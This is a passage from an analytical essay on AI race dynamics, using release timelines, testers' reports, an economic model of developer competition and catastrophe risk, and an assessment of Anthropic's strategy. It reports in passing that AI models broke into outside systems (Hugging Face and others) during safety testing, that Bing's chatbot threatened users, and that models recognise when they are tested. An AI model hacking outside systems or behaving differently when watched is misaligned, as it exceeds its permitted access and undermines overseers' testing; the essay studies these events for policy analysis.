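| Shorter intervals between releases | Companies release early to answer rivals | Research is going faster |
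| Less time for safety tests | It directly shows safety being given up | Tools have improved, or testing starts earlier |
| Staff complaints | Insiders know why managers made a decision | Unhappy employees speak up more, and companies have interests of their own |

Release intervals are probably the easiest measure to misread. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gap between its numbered generations fell from 29 months to 13. If research had become twice as fast, the gap would have halved even if nobody had rushed testing. OpenAI also released important models in between, such as o3, so the numbering is partly a marketing decision.

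Testing time is more informative when compared with the interval between releases. Suppose a company used to release a model every six months after six weeks of tests, and now releases one every three months after three weeks of tests. Testing still takes up about a quarter of the interval. Each model gets less scrutiny, but faster progress alone could explain the reduction. If the tests had fallen to one week, they would take up only about a twelfth of the interval, and competition would be a more likely explanation.

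Spending on safety is also hard to interpret. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are difficult to separate from improvements in product quality, and that fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. Customers won't pay for a chatbot that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to pay for research on disasters that have never happened, and the paper argues that companies neglect this research. A company's "safety" budget could therefore grow under competitive pressure even as its work on catastrophic risk shrinks.

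### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google unveiled LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the paper reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of AI products and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing them. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February, and Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot the next day. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

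This is about as close as a real case comes to competitive pressure without a date effect, because Google already had the model and only became more willing to release it. The extra investment that followed counts toward the date effect that Christiano and Habryka estimated.

Microsoft's case is more troubling. It later confirmed that its chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so some members of the public were using that model five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had begun to insult and threaten people. Fixing the problem after release worked because the system was too weak to do much damage. A company that released a dangerous system the same way might not be able to correct its mistake.

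OpenAI's testing doesn't show the same haste at this stage. GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so those tests must have begun around September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Habryka worried that ChatGPT drew more companies into the race, but Google and Microsoft were already investing heavily in AI. ChatGPT mainly changed how much they thought they would lose by being late. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have gotten everyone's attention anyway, ChatGPT added about three and a half months of competitive pressure at a time when no AI system could have caused a catastrophe, so the direct harm was small. A critic would need to show that some effect lasted, for instance that Google's reviews would have stayed stricter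 for years if the company had first faced its new competitor in the spring.

### The evidence from 2026

The evidence of hurried testing is stronger for recent models. According to The Decoder, testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and people involved described the work as less thorough. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

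These reports can't be combined into a single trend because they describe different people's access. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, several months after the complaints about o3. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, so a tester who gets the final version for only a few days may have seen an earlier one. Axios also describes problems that have little to do with rivals. Larger tests need more computing power, testers often share limited access to a model, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

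Competition is still a good explanation for part of the change. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI. That bears directly on the charge against the safety movement, because they didn't name Anthropic. Their list may have been incomplete, but it suggests that OpenAI would have been under heavy pressure in 2025 even if Anthropic had never existed.

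Time spent on tests before a release may also become a worse measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before anyone decides whether to release it. Something like this happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. For such models, a more useful measure would be how long a company waits before letting its own researchers use them, which Anthropic's 14-day rule covers.

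The most vivid evidence comes from staff. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and its signatories include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how several insiders went further in September 2026. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying of it and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

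Kahn reports that Pachocki, besides asking for more caution at OpenAI, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies share safety standards, and wants outside auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the companies' safety policies. Earlier in the year, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Such statements are unusually good evidence of competitive pressure, because a leader who simply wanted to go fast would have no reason to want everyone to stop. The pressure effect is meant to be the difference between what a company does now and what it would do if its rivals did it too.

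Companies' public statements are weak evidence, however. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits. Bueno de Mesquita suggests, less cynically, that a company might sincerely want rules for everyone because they would let it slow down without losing its place. But that would not explain why a company lobbies against such rules.

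Companies' actions under pressure are harder to fake. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, so competition hadn't become intense enough to prevent any pause. But it later released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, a few days before Pachocki's essay appeared. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't circular for a single company that expects others to build dangerous systems anyway, but in that case the company is making the argument because of the race.

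Coxon's complaint comes closest to attributing the pressure to Anthropic, since it describes a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees can see which competitor their managers talk about, but not how those managers would have behaved if that competitor had never existed. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have faced competition from Google, Meta and xAI. The testimony is therefore much better evidence that pressure is high than that the safety movement created it.

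Governments are under the same kind of pressure. When reporters asked about slowing down that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the situation falls in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, that belief could be self-fulfilling. The United States and China would each race because they expected the other to, even if both preferred to slow down. Evidence about how each would respond if the other slowed down would therefore be more useful for measuring the pressure than another count of testing days.

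## A worked model of adding or restraining one developer

The race models described so far predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through one scenario in months and probabilities. It gives figures for two disputed acts: bringing one more developer to the frontier, as Anthropic's founders did, and slowing one down. The assumptions behind these figures are untested but explicit, so readers can see which ones produce a large effect and which a small one.

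### Computing power, danger and the prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models several identical developers during the takeoff period. Each has computing power that doubles every six months, which it divides among serving customers, capability research (making AI more powerful) and safety research. In the model, a developer at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the speed of progress. But AI also helps with the research, which makes the same amount of computing power ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff as at the start. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in the last three months.

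The danger is that a developer loses control of its AI. A powerful model carries this risk for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds to the risk because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Both risks grow as AI becomes more capable and shrink as researchers learn more about safety. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts every later risk to about 36% of what it would have been. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

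Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39, for example, means a 75% chance.

Each developer's stake is the ordinary value of its business plus a chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. The prize is worth three times that ordinary value. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three are level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake.

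### When a developer stops speeding up

The result depends on five quantities:

- N is the number of developers, which is 3 in the main case.
- r is the discount rate, meaning how much value a payoff loses with each month of waiting. It is 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) measures how much a head start helps. It is 0.075, so each month's lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by about 1.08.
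- π is the prize's share of everything the developers could own between them. With three developers it is one half.
- V is the value of a month, measured here as the cumulative hazard that one more month would remove if all the developers slowed down together.

A developer that did enough extra research to finish a month sooner would gain in two ways. It would receive its payoff earlier, which is worth 0.25% of its stake, and its chance of winning the prize would rise by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. If the rest of its business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, its whole stake is worth 1 + 3/3 = 2 on average. The better chance of the prize is worth 3 × 0.017 = 0.05, which is 2.5% of the stake, or κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols. The two gains together are worth 2.75% of the stake.

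The cost is extra danger. If all three developers finished a month sooner, they would add V to the cumulative hazard, but one developer acting alone adds only a third of that. It keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With these numbers, that is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing developer will accept another month of takeoff only if V is at least that high.

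Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, one of the developers wins the prize whatever the speed, so going faster only gets the group the prize sooner. The group also bears all of the added danger instead of a third of it. The best rule for the developers therefore stops where V = r, which is 0.25% a month, compared with a threshold 33 times as high when they race.

At the racing speed, making takeoff one month longer would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. All three developers would be better off if they took the extra month together, but none would gain by taking it alone.

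### Adding a developer

| Developers | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A third developer shortens the takeoff by almost ten months and adds 22 percentage points of risk. A fourth shortens it by another three and a half months and adds six points. A fifth changes nothing, because the others already use 95% of their computing power for capability research and the model reserves the other 5% for safety.

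The harm from founding Anthropic therefore depends on who else would have been at the frontier. If Anthropic turned a race between OpenAI and Google into a three-way race, the effect is very large. If Meta and xAI would have been serious contenders anyway, Anthropic was the fifth developer and the effect disappears.

The jump from two developers to three is so large because V rises slowly with capability research, from 5.0% a month when developers use 11% of their computing power for it to 8.3% when they use 50%. A moderate change in incentives therefore produces a large change in speed. This response follows from the model's assumptions about danger and safety research, and there is no evidence that real companies would respond so strongly. The results are just as sensitive to κ, which nobody has measured. Halving κ lowers the risk with three developers to 49%, and doubling it raises the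 risk to 81%.

In this version of the model, the date effect accounts for all 22 points, because competition does harm only by shortening the takeoff. Every developer keeps 5% of its computing power for safety however fierce the competition, and the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers.

Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, so a newcomer raises risk even if nobody speeds up. Developers may then do *less* capability research when another joins, but total risk still rises with each addition up to five.

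The common rule's 0.06% is further from a complete halt than it looks, because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months there is nearly 3,000 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than all the computing power the developer had at the start.

The rule counts only the developers' own payoffs, not the lives or interests of anyone else. They still choose such a slow pace because they are very patient and the danger is very high. With a discount rate of 9% a year instead of 3%, the best common rule would give a takeoff of 55 months and a 12% risk.

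### Restraining one developer

If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share on its own, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The effect on the date is much smaller. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the two rivals finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The restrained developer's chance of winning the prize, by contrast, falls from 33% to about 1%.

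Most of the 18-point reduction in risk comes from the drop in the restrained developer's own risk, rather than from the two-month delay. The model makes each developer responsible for a third of the danger, and the restrained developer's third almost vanishes. Even if its rivals had ignored it, the risk would have fallen to about 61%. Dividing the danger this way is reasonable if each company's AI is a separate threat, but one developer's restraint achieves far less if most of the danger comes from whichever company develops advanced AI first.

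The rivals' response is also uncertain. When one developer drops back, the others become more likely to win. If the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, they slow down, because better odds leave them with proportionally less to gain from a further lead. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three developers, the response changes direction when the prize is worth three times the rest of one developer's business, which happens to be exactly what Gan assumes. Under that assumption, rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one developer, but a different guess about the prize could make them either slow down or speed up.

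More moderate restraint has similar limits. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't solve the problem, because each could still gain by breaking it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, independent outside auditors and board committees to review their findings. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

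Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and has just as much to gain from going faster. The accord's audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. But even if every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54% if they raced, compared with 4% under a common rule.

Connor Martin, who used to help negotiate binding national security agreements at the US Treasury, reaches a similar conclusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin points out that the companies only say they "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. They use the word "will" just once, when they promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could matter more than the audits if the companies used them to agree on a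 common pace, although antitrust law might prevent that.

### Better safety research can speed up the race

In the model, safety researchers can also make AI arrive sooner without discovering anything that makes it more capable. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But when takeoff is safer, an extra month reduces the risk by less, so racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

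By the same formula for arrival dates, the takeoff becomes about a month shorter. The risk is still nine points lower than before, although someone who looked only at the date would count the change as harm. In the cases Gan tries, developers' extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit of more productive safety research.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. The results differ because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff, while Fudenberg and Koh's can pause and start again. Real companies can pause too, so better safety research may not make them hurry.

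### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

Two forces make developers go faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each developer counts only a third of the danger it causes, which economists call an externality. Removing one force at a time gives these results:

| Forces at work | Threshold for V | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3% a month | 75% |
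| Only the externality | 0.75% a month | 12% |
| Only the contest | 2.75% a month | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25% a month | 6% |

Removing both forces lowers the risk by 69 points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it to 6%, so the contest seems to account for only 27 points, or 39%.

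Both figures are correct. The two forces multiply each other in the racing threshold, which is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%). The 2.5% comes from the contest, and the 3 comes from each developer counting only a third of the danger. Removing either force also removes much of the other's effect, so the effect they produce together counts toward whichever is removed first.

Gan also reports the average of the two orders, which is 65%. Averaging shares out credit or blame fairly, and the shares always add up to the total, but the average doesn't show what would happen if somebody removed one of the forces. A government needs the third row of the table to see what it would gain by making each developer bear the full cost of the danger it adds.

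Both forces would disappear if every developer published its capability research immediately. None could get ahead, so racing would win nothing. Each developer's research would also move all of them forward together, so the developer would bear the full danger of going faster. In the model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real openness falls well short of this, because companies publish late and keep some findings private, and their foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

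### If the danger is smaller

A 75% chance of catastrophe is a very pessimistic starting point, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25%. The common rule now lowers the risk from 25% to 4%, a difference of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. The contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality is now the larger cause.

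The contest matters less here because of how Gan chose κ. There was no measurement of how much a head start helps, so Gan assumed that developers use half their computing power for capability research and set κ to the value that would make that choice worthwhile. Only a fierce contest can explain such speed when the takeoff is very dangerous, but impatience and the externality explain more of it when the danger is lower. A year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5 in the 75% case, but the formula implies a multiplier of only about 1.12 in the 25% case.

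If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, developers would use at least half their computing power for capability research even without competition. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10% for the risk from AI, but they don't establish that the full-speed risk is below 12%, because they aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average case. A company that spends heavily on capability research may be responding to its rivals, or the danger it faces may be lower than pessimists think, and this method doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A critic who blames competition for the speed of AI needs evidence that managers changed their plans because of a competitor, as Google's did after ChatGPT.

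### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the important inputs come from an invented example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, with three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40%. The paper gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan works out how quickly safety research reduces danger by assuming that a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would also lower the chance of AI takeover to about 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, an extra month would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

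The length of the takeoff has a modest effect on the risk. If it lasts 36 months at full speed and κ stays the same, three racing developers face a 66% risk instead of 75%. With a nine-month takeoff, the risk is 77%. The contest still accounts for about 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule when it is counted first. These results check the arithmetic, but they can't show whether the scenario resembles the real world.

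Holding each developer's research share constant also makes slowing down look less useful than it could be. The AI Futures Project argues that a rule of this kind gains most of its extra time while AI is relatively weak, but time is most valuable near the end. A rule that tightened as AI became more dangerous might achieve the same safety with less delay. Constant shares also prevent developers from reacting to each other during the takeoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a return to racing can persuade firms to hold back now, and a 75% chance of catastrophe may be high enough to rule out permanent racing in their model. So one developer's restraint could achieve more than Gan's 27% if its rivals could see it and respond.

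Foreign competition, by contrast, would make a domestic rule less effective. The common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped completely. American companies bound by a domestic rule would lose their lead long before the 69-month takeoff ended. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, which gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47% chance of catastrophe. For a rule that binds only American companies, 47% is a more realistic figure than 6%. Reaching 6% would require something like the agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040*.

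The model also fixes each developer's safety share at 5%, which real companies can change. It therefore can't show whether a new competitor would make the others cut their safety teams or skip tests, and any harm of that kind would add to the 22 points. The developers are also identical, so the risk is the same whichever one wins. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more or less careful than the company it would displace has to estimate the value of Anthropic's lead separately.

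## Did a more careful developer gain the lead, and does it use it?

Anthropic's founders think it matters a great deal which developer wins. Lawfare quotes the company calling its existence "a calculated bet." Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

That bet rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
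|---|---|---|
| The developer is more careful than whoever would lead without it | It takes precautions that its rivals skip in the same situation | It has the same accidents as its rivals and handles them no better |
| It is ahead | Rivals need months to match its best unreleased models | Rivals match them within weeks |
| It will spend its lead on safety when that is costly | It stops making its AI more capable while a rival catches up | It always finds a reason to carry on, or drops a promise when keeping it would hurt |
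| Its conduct changes what rivals do or what the law requires | Rivals copy a precaution they had resisted, or its support gets a stronger law passed | Rivals would have done the same anyway, or they copy only its speed |

A company can influence its rivals without leading them, so the claim about influence could be true even if Anthropic isn't ahead. The other claims depend on one another. A careful company in second place has no lead to use, and if it were ahead but never used its lead, it would only build the same dangerous system somewhat better.

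### Karnofsky's "successful, careful AI lab"

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) made the fullest early case for such a company. The critic who blamed Anthropic for three to five months of acceleration was responding to this plan. Karnofsky imagined a developer that is at least moderately competitive and much more worried about alignment than its peers. It could pay for a lot of safety research. It could also develop good security and governance practices, which others would adopt because copying what works is much easier than inventing it. With a lead of several months, it could use AI systems of roughly human ability to work on alignment or to produce convincing evidence of danger.

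Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and that she owned significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also called helping AI companies the trickiest idea on his list, and the one with the biggest downside. Outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a company's leaders will behave well, because until AI is truly dangerous, the leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to do good later. One reader feared that every AI company would see itself as the careful one, and doubted that such a company would know when to stop.

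By July 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, and he defended the idea again in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A careful company bears a "safety tax", the effort it puts into safety while its rivals put theirs into winning. He thought Anthropic could spare this effort because many of its best people had joined in order to work on safety. When the interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might soon leave no effort to spare for safety, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

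His main argument was that most of the other players don't want to slow down. He said they would be delighted to have a better chance of winning if Anthropic withdrew. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected only a slight slowdown and thought the overall result would be bad. He said he would look foolish if the others turned out to have secretly wanted to slow down.

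A joint slowdown may have a little support now, since the insiders who called for one in 2026 included the head of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's chief scientist. But Karnofsky named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Chinese developers as unlikely to want one, and we can infer little about them from those appeals.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei calls the strategy the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using the competition for staff and customers to spread them. It doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

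In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but thinks it could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it wants praised.

Amodei defended the whole strategy on X on 21 October 2026, in reply to a list of nine things that made Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, doubt Anthropic. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. He argued that the race to the top is "hugely more effective if the company practicing [it] is at the frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

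Four of Calvin's complaints were about growth. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily to speed up its own research, and was using Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei said all this was ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. The growth also follows from his strategy, because a company that needs to be at the frontier to do good has to keep up with the other companies there.

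Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, since being ahead "also accelerates the field". In 2023 Karnofsky thought a careful company could mostly avoid this by never releasing anything more advanced than other companies had released. A company that tries to lead gives up that safeguard. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence makes others race too, and that the company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. The case for leading, rather than just taking part, therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

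### Is Anthropic more careful than the alternative?

The benefit of founding Anthropic depends on the difference between Anthropic and whichever company would otherwise lead, which could be Google or a version of OpenAI that Anthropic's founders never left. That version might have been more careful than today's OpenAI, so today's OpenAI is the wrong comparison. The founding may have created a more careful company while making OpenAI less careful.

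There is decent evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI as it actually exists. Some of it comes from critics, who have no reason to flatter the company. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday use. Mowshowitz credits the company with a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture. Some of its precautions also drive customers away. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point for their own models.

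The accidents of 2026 don't suggest that Anthropic is more careful, however. Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin complained that Anthropic then wrote to Congress blaming the incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals, an account it later walked back. Amodei concedes that the company could have handled this better. Telling lawmakers plainly what went wrong is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so the letter is a bad sign for how Anthropic would behave when more was at stake.

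People have also ranked the companies' safety by their technology, which is a poor guide. In 2023 one of Karnofsky's readers argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would be much safer winners than DeepMind, because DeepMind relied on reinforcement learning, which the reader thought would make AI seek power. Reinforcement learning has since become central at several of the leading companies, so this difference has mostly disappeared. A difference in how managers make decisions could last longer, but it is harder to see from outside.

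### How far ahead is it?

Amodei estimates that the gap between American frontier companies is seldom more than a few months, and that their lead over China is seldom more than 6–12 months. His estimate deserves some weight because he can see Anthropic's unreleased models, but he can't see his rivals' unreleased models, and neither can anyone else outside those companies.

This secrecy makes public rankings unreliable. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, which are exceptionally good at hacking, in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In between, a comparison of the models on sale would have left out Anthropic's best models. Rivals may have been holding back similar ones. When the true gap between companies is a few months, a four-month delay in one company's release is enough to make a ranking put the wrong company first.

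A small lead today is also weak evidence of who will be ahead when it matters. By the formula in Gan's model, a three-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%. So a decision that gives Anthropic three more months has a leadership effect of roughly six percentage points. Founding the company had a much larger effect, because Anthropic's chance would otherwise have been zero.

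### What has Anthropic given up?

The hardest claim to check is that a leading developer would use its lead to improve safety. The real test comes when AI is close to being dangerous and a rival is close behind, and by then it may be too late to act on the result. Until then, the best evidence is the developer's earlier decisions.

| When | What Anthropic did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Held back the first version of Claude for about six months | A chance to launch before ChatGPT |
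| February 2026 | Removed its commitments to pause on its own | Nothing: the change gave it more freedom |
| February–June 2026 | Kept its Mythos-class models from the general public | Revenue, and part of its lead in released models |
| November 2026 | Postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Up to six weeks of its position against rivals |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first Claude partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences, and it counts in the company's favour. But the race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT, since a company acting alone can hold back a race only until a rival starts it.

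Anthropic's February 2026 change to its responsible scaling policy points the other way. In 2023 it became the first company to adopt such a policy, which sets out the precautions it must take once its AI can do certain dangerous things. Earlier versions committed it to stop if it couldn't take them. The third version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

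Karnofsky had given a fuller defence in July 2025, when much of his job at Anthropic was working on this policy. He said it is unwise for companies to make ironclad promises in a field that changes quickly, because a promise may later look like a mistake. He argued that people who want to judge a company should look at everything it has done, and that those who can't do that don't need to trust any AI company.

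That is sensible advice for judging a company, but a promise to stop matters most when the company would rather not stop. It can also affect rivals, since other firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors slow down only if the commitment is convincing. The timing doesn't help Anthropic's case either, because it dropped the promise in the same month that it first had its Mythos-class models. This doesn't prove a connection, as Karnofsky was already discussing a new version of the policy seven months earlier. Still, the promise is weak evidence that Anthropic would have stopped, because the company dropped it shortly before it might have had to give something up to keep it.

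The restricted release of Mythos is better evidence. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models, which gave them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tools. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had such models, it said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Those eight months fit Amodei's estimate of the gap with China, and Anthropic had used about half of them to prepare.

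Still, Anthropic mainly gave up sales by keeping the models off the market. It could go on using them in its own research, so its progress towards more dangerous models needn't have slowed. Mowshowitz also thinks that in several of the nine cases on Amodei's list, other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did, in ways the public couldn't easily see.

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is more impressive than a pause after an accident because no incident had prompted it. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay is almost half of the lead. But other research continued, which is why the estimated research setback is only two or three days. Anthropic therefore risked its market position much more than its research lead.

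One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would reduce its research lead. But the commenter added that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If OpenAI did slow down that much, Anthropic lost less ground by delaying than it seems to have.

The strategy ultimately requires a different sacrifice. Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that if nobody manages to stop the race, careful companies should agree to pause when their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, use that AI for alignment research, and release the result at the last moment before a reckless competitor overtakes them. CA23 thinks Anthropic is already following a version of this plan on its own, but expects its lead to be less than a month.

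The benefit depends heavily on the size of the lead. At the rate Bostrom assumes for the first few months after AGI, one month of research removes about 10% of the remaining risk, and three months remove about 26%. If the risk starts at 20%, a company that uses a one-month lead for this research lowers the risk by about two percentage points, compared with about five for a three-month lead. If there is only an even chance that the company will stop, the expected benefit is half as large. The months of delay count towards the date effect, not leadership.

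People who expect the more careful developer not to stop can point to OpenAI, which also began as a careful alternative and received Open Philanthropy's money on that basis. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, guessed that OpenAI had lived up to about 40% of its early promises and said he didn't want to be "tricked again". OpenAI is only one example, but few other companies have faced the same temptation.

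### Has it changed its rivals or the law?

Responsible scaling policies are probably the strongest example of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic adopted the first one, and Wiblin said in 2025 that almost all AI companies were using something similar. CA23 also says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But the idea came from conversations in 2023 between Karnofsky, Christiano and staff at METR, who didn't depend on Anthropic for it and might have persuaded another company to go first. Anthropic's contribution was an early working example, so it should get credit for how much sooner other companies adopted their policies as a result, and for any company that would never have adopted one otherwise.

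If rivals copied Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to weaken them. They can now say that even the company with the best reputation for safety found such promises impractical. Anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading these policies should also check what happened to rivals' versions after February 2026.

More recently, in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. He notes that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic may have helped bring about that recommendation, but Pachocki was asking for outside auditors in the same month, so both companies may have been responding to the same worries.

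Amodei's best example of Anthropic's influence on legislation is SB 53, California's AI safety law. He says that Anthropic played a key role in getting it passed when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and that the company argued for a stronger version. A frontier developer's support carries more weight than most because it weakens the argument that the industry couldn't operate under the rules. But to know whether Anthropic's support made a difference, we would need to know how legislators would have voted without it, and Amodei, as Anthropic's CEO, is not a neutral judge.

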